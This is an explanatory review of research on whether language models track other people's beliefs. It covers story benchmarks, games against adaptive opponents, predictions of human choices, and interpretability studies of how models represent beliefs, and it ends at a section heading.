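Many newer systems are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, running Claude both with and without reasoning. Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the Sally-Anne task and its second-order version.

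They also used the Strange Stories, a test from 1994 in which characters lie, joke, bluff or speak sarcastically and the reader has to explain why they said something untrue. GPT-5 answered everything correctly, and the other models made only partial mistakes. In one story, a father asks his son to clean the kitchen. The son also tries to clean the cupboards, and a packet of flour bursts everywhere. The father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok both considered sarcasm, but decided he hadn't noticed the flour.

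*Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and a human control group on an adapted version of the Strange Stories. The researchers varied how many useful clues each text contained and whether it contained distractions. The performance of earlier and smaller models depended heavily on the number of clues. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did about as well as people even in the hardest conditions.

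The broadest of these tests is *CogToM*, for which Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Each model answered every question five times with the options in different orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would not affect its score. Guessing would score 25%. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal speech. Scores on the older kinds of task are so close to 100% that those tasks hardly distinguish recent models.

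Ullman's transparent bag is also no longer a problem for models, at least in its original form. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on his alterations, in case the published ones were in the models' training data. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains toys but is labelled as containing shoes. GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning all got full marks on it. In another, Jake puts the toys in the box himself and writes the false label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that he would believe the label, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. Excluding two stories that nearly every model failed, Claude earned 100% of the marks with reasoning and 70% without it.

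De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. The shoe-box correction is consistent with this conclusion, although a follow-up question can itself be a hint that the first answer was wrong. Their set of altered stories also has only 14 questions.

### Where they still go wrong

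The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, so newer models may no longer fail in some of the ways described below. The clearest failures occur when a model has to work out what a character can see.

In one of the two stories that the models failed, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves too. The question is where Adu will look for the flower when he comes back into the room. In the usual version, someone hides the object inside a container, so Adu would look where he left it. Here the flower is in plain view, and he should see it on the suitcase as he walks in. Every model answered "the chest", and Claude's summary of its reasoning described the story as a "classic false belief task". In the other story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium. GPT-5 earned partial credit on it and the other models earned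 none.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who pictures the room. This fits an earlier finding by Pi and colleagues that many errors on Ullman's original alterations came from poor knowledge of the physical world. Models often answered correctly once the text stated that a person can see through a transparent bag.

Another explanation is that models have learned the false-belief test too well and give its usual answer whenever a story resembles it. Results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, and that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, give some support for this. The results are from a reworded version of ToMi, a large set of stories modelled on the Sally-Anne task. The character's belief is false in some stories and true in others.

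| Model | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A model that tracked what each character had seen should do well on both true and false beliefs. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini were almost perfect on false beliefs but poor on true ones; they answered as if every character were mistaken. A test with only false-belief stories would have missed this. Longer reasoning doesn't consistently affect this problem. At higher effort settings, o3-mini's score on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, while the full o1 model's rose from 37% to 49%.

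CogToM found the same weakness with different materials. On tasks about what someone else perceives, the median accuracy was about 20%, no better than guessing, although human annotators almost always agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which asks whether a person knows what is somewhere, given whether they have looked. Children learn to connect seeing with knowing before they understand hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that models match patterns in language and lack the grounding in perception that children start from. However, some of the perception tasks require mentally rotating a scene from a written description, which tests spatial reasoning as much as understanding of other people. Models were also told to give only the letter of their answer, without any reasoning, so the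 scores probably understate what GPT-5.1 can do.

### Listing who believes what

A single question about Sally covers very little of what a reader has to keep track of. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models to list all of each character's relevant beliefs in a story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The list should include Bob's belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the box, since Bob doesn't know she moved it. A model can get this belief wrong and still say correctly that Bob will look in the box.

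The benchmark has 895 stories from ToMBench and 22,343 reference beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues scored the models' lists of beliefs by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model omits reference beliefs or adds beliefs that match none of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 61.6, and answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. The gap between these figures is less informative than it looks, because F1 depends on the reference lists, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, and on the judge of the matches, which was GPT-5. When Llama 3.3 judged the matches instead, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points. On 21 stories with reference lists written by people, Claude itself scored only 73.

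Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the models' ranking changed little when a different judge scored them. Gemma 3, a mid-sized open model from Google, came second at listing beliefs and last of nine at answering the questions, so the two tasks don't measure the same thing. The researchers also found that some models answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent.

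When models had to label beliefs supplied to them, one of their weakest points was identifying whether a belief was private, shared or public. Their accuracy on this ranged from 56% to 75%, whereas eight of the ten models scored above 92% on how deeply one belief was nested in another. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), describes a prompting method in which the model first cuts the story down to the events that a character knows about, then answers from the shortened version. The survey reports that models could nearly solve the ToMi benchmark if they carried out the first step perfectly. Models therefore seem to have more difficulty working out who had access to which information than drawing conclusions from it.

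### Beliefs that have changed

An assistant sometimes needs to know what a person used to believe. If the brother turned down an offer for the house before he learned about a tax bill, his refusal makes sense only given what he believed then. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested this with 5,794 questions about conversations in which a speaker's mind changes at a planned point. In their example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice.

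When a character's belief changed during a conversation, six models identified the current belief 63.9% of the time on average. They identified the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they had the whole conversation. They identified when the change happened 67.5% of the time. The smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 12.1% on earlier beliefs, well below chance, which suggests that it favored a particular wrong answer, presumably the updated belief.

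Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to recency bias in human memory, but they did not give the questions to people. A language model wrote the conversations, and automatic filters chose which to keep, with no human check. None of the six models tested was a frontier reasoning model. The strongest, Llama 3.3, scored 71.3% on current beliefs and 40.9% on earlier ones. The result is good evidence of a weakness in older and smaller models, but it is not known whether GPT-5 or its successors share it.

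### Other languages

*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2026) tested models including DeepSeek R1 in five languages. The models understood all five well, but their accuracy on questions about mental states varied between languages. The study's 2025 preprint interprets this as a sign that the reasoning may be superficial, since a real grasp of belief shouldn't depend on the language of the story. That is plausible but uncertain, because models may simply have had less practice at reasoning of any kind in some languages. CogToM found only marginal differences between Chinese and English, both of which have a great deal of training text.

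### Contamination, shortcuts and trick questions

Researchers have tried to prevent models from recalling published stories by writing new ones. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored only slightly above chance on carefully balanced questions that could not have been in the training text. But Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", where a company updates its model on the examples it failed. This raises the score even if the model handles unfamiliar stories no better than before. They recommend testing open models whose weights don't change.

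Language models also help write the newer benchmarks. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the scenes and answers in CogToM and then took the test. Tong and colleagues had 42 graduate students check the material, which should have removed most wrong answers, but the scenes may still favor the model that wrote them.

Models can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Test writers respond with stories designed to defeat such shortcuts, but the extra details can cause failures that have nothing to do with beliefs. For example, a model that doesn't know what "transparent" implies will get Sam's belief wrong for that reason alone.

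The wording of a story can also mislead. Suppose the story of the transparent bag adds that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents. Anyone watching the scene would take that for granted, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentions it and infer that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues think that training models to be cooperative may make them especially prone to reading meaning into such remarks. The story about Adu also contains hints that he is mistaken, both in the statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away and in the question of where he will "look". De Haan and colleagues did not test any people on this story, so nobody knows how many adults would also answer "the chest".

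People don't always agree on the answers to these tests, which makes human answers a less obvious standard. Before arbitration, pairs of annotators for CogToM gave the same answer to only 72% of the questions about second-order false beliefs in naturalistic stories. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance every time instead of assuming it is perfect.

### Matching answers and having the ability

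Even with a flawless test, people would disagree about what passing means. Hu and colleagues point out that crediting a model with theory of mind can mean that it gives the same answers as people, or that it infers mental states from actions by the same computation. They illustrate the difference with a program that looks up products in a stored table. It matches a person who can multiply on every problem in the table, and adding an entry fixes each failure, but the program never learns to multiply. In their view, the optimistic studies mostly showed matching answers and the pessimistic ones mostly showed different computations, so both could be right.

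Hu and colleagues want tests that target the computation behind understanding other minds, which might be inverse planning. Such tests change the situation but keep the principle the same. For example, a system might learn from scenes in which someone crosses a bridge to avoid walking around a pit, and then be tested on a scene in which someone can go through a hole in a wall. They doubt that adding more kinds of task, as CogToM does, will settle whether a system understands other minds, because nobody can list every behaviour that such understanding makes possible.

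De Haan and colleagues take the opposite view and treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. Keller and Eisenmann, who hold an intermediate position, point out that theory of mind looks different across human cultures and in people with different neurological profiles, so a model might have a form of it that fails in unfamiliar places. The disagreement matters less for predicting how an assistant will treat its users, because a model that relies on a stored table will fail on problems that aren't in it. Someone who cares only about behaviour therefore also has reason to vary the stories until performance breaks down, which is how researchers found the low scores on true beliefs. Looking for the computation inside the model is a separate line of research.

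Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call most of the benchmarks broken for a different reason. The questions test only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do. They don't test "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt sensibly to a partner's behaviour, which is what matters in an interaction. Psychologists can use story tests as a proxy for social skill in people, but Riemer and colleagues think it is a fallacy to assume the same of machines. Many of the open models they tested predicted a partner's behaviour well but adapted to it badly, even when the partner followed very simple rules.

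Their evidence is from 2024, and newer models may be better at using such knowledge. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored higher than people on false-belief tasks that require planning and action. But this was a different kind of test, so the objection to the story format still applies.

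## Tests in which beliefs about others must guide prediction or action

Many leading language models can tell what a person knows but fail to use it when predicting what she will do. In one test, a can of Pringles in a supermarket has mouldy crisps inside, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. Nearly every leading language model correctly answers that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but many of the same models predict that she will report it instead of paying. An assistant needs to use such knowledge more often than it needs to state it, because users rarely ask an assistant what they themselves believe.

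### From knowing to predicting

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on stories like Mary's. Language models drafted 3,600 two-sentence stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound. Each story contains a fact that the main character has no way of knowing, but avoids words like "sees" and "believes" that might hint at the answer. The model must say whether the character is aware of the fact, then which of two actions the character will probably take. It is then told that the character took the expected action and must say whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

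| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's score of 15% is far worse than guessing, so its errors were systematic. It judged Mary as if she had read the story. In another example, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned at length about the danger of snakebite and gave the same answer, without considering that the neighbour can't see into the toolbox.

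Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9% on predicting actions and 84.1% on judging them, so it could evidently reason from Mary's ignorance but didn't do so unprompted. GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on actions but only 42.2% on judgments. Some of the errors on judgments may come from the wording, since a model could take "reasonable" to mean that buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. The prediction question doesn't have this ambiguity, yet GPT-5 did no better on it than Claude 3 Opus, a much weaker model from early 2024.

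### One problem in two settings

A model that understands how beliefs and desires lead to actions should be able to apply that understanding to problems that look different but have the same logical structure. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two such problems.

In the first setting, Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what Jason believes is in each container and which fruits he likes, and GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open. In the second, the character is at a foreign film festival, choosing between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. He believes that each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Waiting replaces walking and genres replace fruit, so each of the 243 cases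 in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other.

In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions came closest to those of a simple program that weighs beliefs, desires and costs together, which would have counted as a success on a conventional benchmark. But its predictions in one setting correlated at only 0.48 with its predictions for the matching cases in the other. The researchers also told GPT-4o what the character did and asked what he must have believed or wanted. The beliefs it inferred agreed fairly well across the settings (a correlation of 0.78), but the desires hardly agreed (0.18).

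One explanation is that GPT-4o has a separate small theory for each kind of situation. If so, its answers within a setting should still be consistent, because inferring a mental state from an action is the reverse of predicting the action from the mental state. Suppose GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples. Given that he dislikes apples and everything else is unchanged, it should then predict that he walks to the basket. It often failed such checks in both settings, even though the researchers accepted any inferred mental state from which it predicted the observed action.

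The comparison between settings is a little unfair to the model, because a sensible person may object more to waiting 85 minutes than to walking 50 steps. The check within each setting avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence. Muchovej and colleagues ran it on only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024.

### Games against an opponent who adapts

Repeated games test a player's beliefs about an opponent without asking about them, because a player who misjudges what the opponent thinks loses points. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two such games. In each run, a fresh copy of a model played from the start.

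In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when there is an inspection and shirking when there isn't. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would change the employee's expectations. The human players thought it was a person. The researchers also tested some models with a prompt to predict the employer's choice before each move.

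| Player | Average payoff per round | With the predict-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | 0.448 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as people, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did badly because they worked in under 5% of rounds and so barely responded to the employer. The predict-first prompt raised GPT-4.1 to human level and considerably improved the other two.

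It is unclear whether the prompt made the models think about the employer's mind. Sohail and colleagues found that mathematical models of opponent-tracking fitted the AI models' choices better with the prompt, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Both still earned more with the prompt, perhaps because making a prediction each round stopped them from repeating the same move. Across all the groups, players who switched moves more often tended to earn more.

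Only DeepSeek and GPT-5 played the second game, which was rock-paper-scissors in blocks of 40 rounds against algorithms that reasoned at three depths. The simplest algorithm did not model the player's thinking. The second did, and the third also took into account that the player might be modelling the algorithm in turn. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with letters so that the models could not rely on habits from the familiar game.

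GPT-5 scored above the human average against every opponent. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. Asking DeepSeek to predict first made this drop smaller but did not raise its overall score. A model fitted to the choices suggested that GPT-5 reasoned one step deeper than each opponent, which is the right amount. The evidence that people did this was clear only for the simplest opponent. However, players who more often reasoned at the right depth did not score reliably higher, so this may not explain GPT-5's success.

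The conditions also favoured the models. Their prompts listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three or four seconds. People did better in other comparisons. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that six models adapted more slowly than people in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. *Not Yet* (2026) reports tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. The more than 200 people who took part outperformed popular language models, which submitted simpler, more stereotyped strategies.

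### Winning without knowing the opponent's mind

A player can win without understanding the opponent, so Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, scored payoffs and understanding separately. They used a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. The opponents were algorithms, so the researchers could look up exactly what each opponent predicted the model would do and how likely that opponent was to make each move.

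A player can win this game with inaccurate beliefs about the opponent. The seeker should go left whether the probability that the hider will go left is 51% or 99%. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves improved its results against a sophisticated opponent, both as hider and as seeker. But when researchers asked the model after training how likely each move was, its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%.

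GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had trouble inferring what the opponent expected it to do. Given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probabilities of the opponent's moves almost perfectly. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's expectations from past rounds, and its estimates were again worse than always answering 50%. In another test, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the actual belief, and it chose the best move in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36.

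In both the crisps test and hide-and-seek, performance jumped once the other person's belief was stated plainly to the model. Models in the crisps test had easily inferred Mary's belief but didn't use it, whereas GPT-5.4 couldn't infer its opponent's belief in hide-and-seek but used it well when told. This suggests that an assistant could do better if its software recorded what a user knows and gave it that record in plain words, provided the record was correct. The hide-and-seek evidence is limited, however, because the 54 decisions came from only six matches, and a crude rule for reacting to the supplied belief might have done as well.

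### Giving someone a belief

A planner also has to work out what would cause someone to hold a belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tests this by reversing the false-belief task. The model gets a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but it can't persuade anyone through conversation. To succeed, it might let Liam watch Ava enter the break room, send Liam away and then move Ava.

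The researchers gave six models 600 of these tasks and wrote matching ordinary questions to compare acting with answering. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question about the story correctly. The results below are for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Passed by acting | Passed by answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
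| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |

For the first three models, the gap between answering questions and acting is as wide as in SimpleToM, but GPT-5 has no such gap. It passed 74 tasks by acting even though it failed the matching questions, which is hard to explain if answering is just an easier step in completing the task. The researchers suggest that because developers increasingly train models as agents, the models may now do better at tasks than at answering questions.

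GPT-5 was also the only model to do better than the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag display. Its success varied more than theirs when the same problem was set in different places, such as a hotel or a military base. GPT-5 may be relying partly on associations with the setting, while people probably use one general skill in all of them. The task was also easier than it would be in real life because the characters always went where the model sent them.

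### Expecting people to be too rational

All of these opponents and characters followed rules. Real people often don't choose what is best for them, so predictions that assume they do will often be wrong, even when their beliefs and goals are known. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Under a standard model of rational choice, people pick the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

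People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. More capable models' predictions followed the rule more closely, with correlations of 0.57 for the small Llama 3 model, 0.80 for the larger one and over 0.90 for the two GPT-4 models. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what the human participants had chosen.

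The way the models answered could explain part of the effect, because people split on many of these gambles and a forecaster who always names the likelier choice will look too decisive. But the models made much the same error when the researchers asked what percentage of people would pick each option. In terms of inverse planning, they set too high a value for β, the number for how reliably people choose the better option.

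People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second experiment, models judged how strongly each of 47 choices among groups of sweets showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking one would infer by assuming that the chooser was rational. GPT-4o had learned how people explain each other's choices better than how they make them, which may be why its simulations of people seem convincing to human readers. The researchers did not ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o was worse at that than a person would be.

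These models date from 2024, and later studies have tested related questions instead of repeating the gambles. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer as particular people would, then checked for 16 effects found in the human sample, such as the sunk-cost fallacy. Most of the models reproduced between five and seven of the effects, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. In one task, the best strategy was to always bet on the more likely outcome. All the simulated people did so, compared with 30% of the real people.

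In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of the others, they all choose zero. Real people choose higher numbers, so zero usually loses. Larger models choose lower numbers than smaller ones, and past a certain size their choices move towards zero and away from those of people, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). They also reason to the same depth throughout a repeated game, whereas people adjust.

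Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) gave language models many of the experiments that economists use to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference, but tended to give the rational answer on questions of belief. The models were answering for themselves, though, and a model could in principle answer rationally while still predicting that people would not. Some newer models still predict that people will be more rational than they are, but results from DeepSeek V4-Flash suggest that this isn't inevitable.

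### Partners who expect copies of themselves

Systems that don't use language can make the same kind of error. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and must fetch onions, cook soup and serve it without getting in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), trained agents on a simplified version by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. The agents worked extremely well together but much worse with a human partner, because they had learned to rely on a partner who moves exactly as they would. If the human takes a different route around the counter, the agent may block the path or wait for an onion that the human isn't bringing.

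Self-play causes less trouble in two-player contests such as chess, because an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that prepared for a perfect opponent. In a shared kitchen, a partner's unexpected move hurts both players, so a wrong assumption about the partner can greatly reduce their joint performance.

Carroll and colleagues improved the agent's play with people by recording people playing together, training a model to imitate them, and having the agent practise with that model. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues instead trained a varied group of self-play agents and saved copies from early in training, when the agents were still unskilled. A new agent that practised with the whole group worked better with people than one trained with imitations of them, and people preferred it as a partner. It had learned to cope with many kinds of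 partner without being taught anything about human beliefs.

### What games leave out

Games have advantages over stories as a test because the score is objective, the situation changes with every move, and a model can't pass by recalling a published answer. When the opponent is an algorithm, researchers can also determine exactly how accurate the model's beliefs about it are. But an algorithm's inner state is not a human mind, and human opponents are rare in this research. According to *BehaviorBench* (2026), most studies of strategic play have language models play against each other, and few use records of human players.

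Games also give players much of the information that an assistant has to find out for itself. Players know what each of them wants, which moves are possible and, after each round, how well they did. A player who knows that the employer wants to catch shirkers only has to work out when the employer will check. Someone who asks an assistant for a shorter letter may not say what the letter is for, and may never mention that the assistant cut the wrong paragraph. Games can therefore show that a model fails to use what it knows about another person, but a high score is weak evidence that the model would notice what matters to someone without being told.

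## What models compute internally when they track beliefs

A correct answer about Sally doesn't show whether a model worked out her belief or just recognised the type of story. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for the computation, and several groups have done this for simple false-belief stories.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer contains dozens of attention heads, which carry information from one token's activations to another's. The activations at the last token of a question must contain whatever the model needs to begin its answer.

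A probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Suppose researchers have a thousand stories and know in each case whether the main character believes a certain statement. They record the activations for each story and fit a weighted sum of them that predicts the character's belief. If the sum also works on new stories, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

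Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information about beliefs in its activations. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. In steering, they add a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations, often the average difference between the activations for two kinds of prompt. If the added pattern changes the answer as predicted and a random pattern of the same size does not, the altered activations probably contribute to the answer.

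### Earlier findings

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Probes on many attention heads could detect what was really in the pitcher. Probes on most heads could not detect Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

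Steering these heads towards "true for Noor, false in reality" raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 66% and lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. It got both versions right for 58% of stories, up from 31%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mostly to have made DeepSeek-7B more likely to call characters mistaken. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found heads that encode a protagonist's belief in a model that also processes video.

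*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that altering as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, could sharply lower its scores on false-belief tasks. The average score of one Llama 3 model fell from 62% to 49%. The effect was not specific to theory of mind. The same changes made models worse at repeating a passage accurately and at a broad test of knowledge, apparently because they disrupted how the models keep track of word positions. Wu and colleagues found no such parameters in Jamba, which handles word positions differently.

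### How a model finds the right belief

These studies show that models contain information about beliefs and that it affects their answers, but not how a model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps between the two in Llama-3-70B and found similar results in two other models. In the test stories, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

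The model tags each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. It stores the tags for the character and the container with the matching drink. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their tags to find the matching drink's tag, then uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. In programming, this is called following a pointer, a piece of data that gives the location of a value instead of the value itself.

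The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with another story, in which Carla comes first and her container holds tea. The researchers copied activations from the last token of this story's prompt into the original run. When they copied from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so the activations there already held the word. When they copied from a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for Carla in both stories. Those activations must have represented something like "the drink mentioned first", which is beer in the original story.

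When the text also states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback to include those actions in what Bob knows. But here the text states who can see whom, which models often fail to infer when they read ordinary stories. The experiment therefore explains how a model uses this information, but not how it would infer it.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

None of these steps seems to require any notion of a mind. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (November 2026) tested this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* by comparing beliefs with other things that can go out of date. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and repeated some of the analyses in Gemma-2-27B.

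In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck. In the matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. The third version is a few lines of Python code that make a list called `a`, create `b` from it, and then change an item in `a`. If the code uses `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps the old item, as Alice keeps her old belief. If it uses `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too, as Alice's belief would if she watched the truck move.

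Sahin and colleagues wanted to separate whether a belief is out of date from what the right answer is, so they paired the story in which Alice misses the move with one in which she watches the truck go from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The right answer is "Elm Avenue" in both, but her belief is out of date only in the first. Other pairs changed only the answer, or changed both the answer and whether the belief was out of date. For each pair, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run to the other and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the two places. Doing this for all 1,920 heads in Qwen showed which heads matter for each kind of change.

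Attention heads that respond to divergence, a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, are concentrated in layers 29 to 35. Heads that fetch the answer are concentrated in layers 36 to 46. The two profiles had a correlation of only 0.26, so they involve largely different heads. When the divergence and the answer changed together, the sum of the two profiles had a correlation of 0.98 with the result. Gemma showed the same arrangement.

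The divergence profiles were very similar across the three tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. Oddly, the belief profile was more like the profile for Python code than the one for photographs.

Similar profiles could still come from different signals, so the researchers also steered 22 of the divergence heads. They calculated a direction, the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts, in one task and applied it in another. On belief prompts, the direction from photographs moved the model's preference towards the other answer by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for the direction from beliefs and 15.6 for the direction from code. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token, and each logit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives each effect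 as a percentage of what the task's own direction achieved.

| Prompts being steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The transfer to beliefs is striking, but transfer in the other direction is much weaker, perhaps partly because the researchers chose the 22 heads for their effect on belief prompts. The results for photographs and code don't rule out some mechanisms specific to each task.

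The divergence signal seems to work by directing the later heads' attention. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues removed the signal from false-belief prompts just before those heads, and the heads' attention shifted from the truck's old location to its current one. Adding the signal to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect. The model's answers were harder to change. Adding the signal switched the answer to the other location in 31% of the true-belief stories, and removing it did so in only 5% of the false-belief ones, so the signal is one of several influences on the answer.

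In the stories, the out-of-date answer is always the place mentioned first, so heads that track word order could appear to track divergence. The researchers used the code prompts to separate these two possibilities by keeping the correct answer in the same position in both programs. Copying the heads' outputs still had nearly its full effect.

### The comparison with the brain

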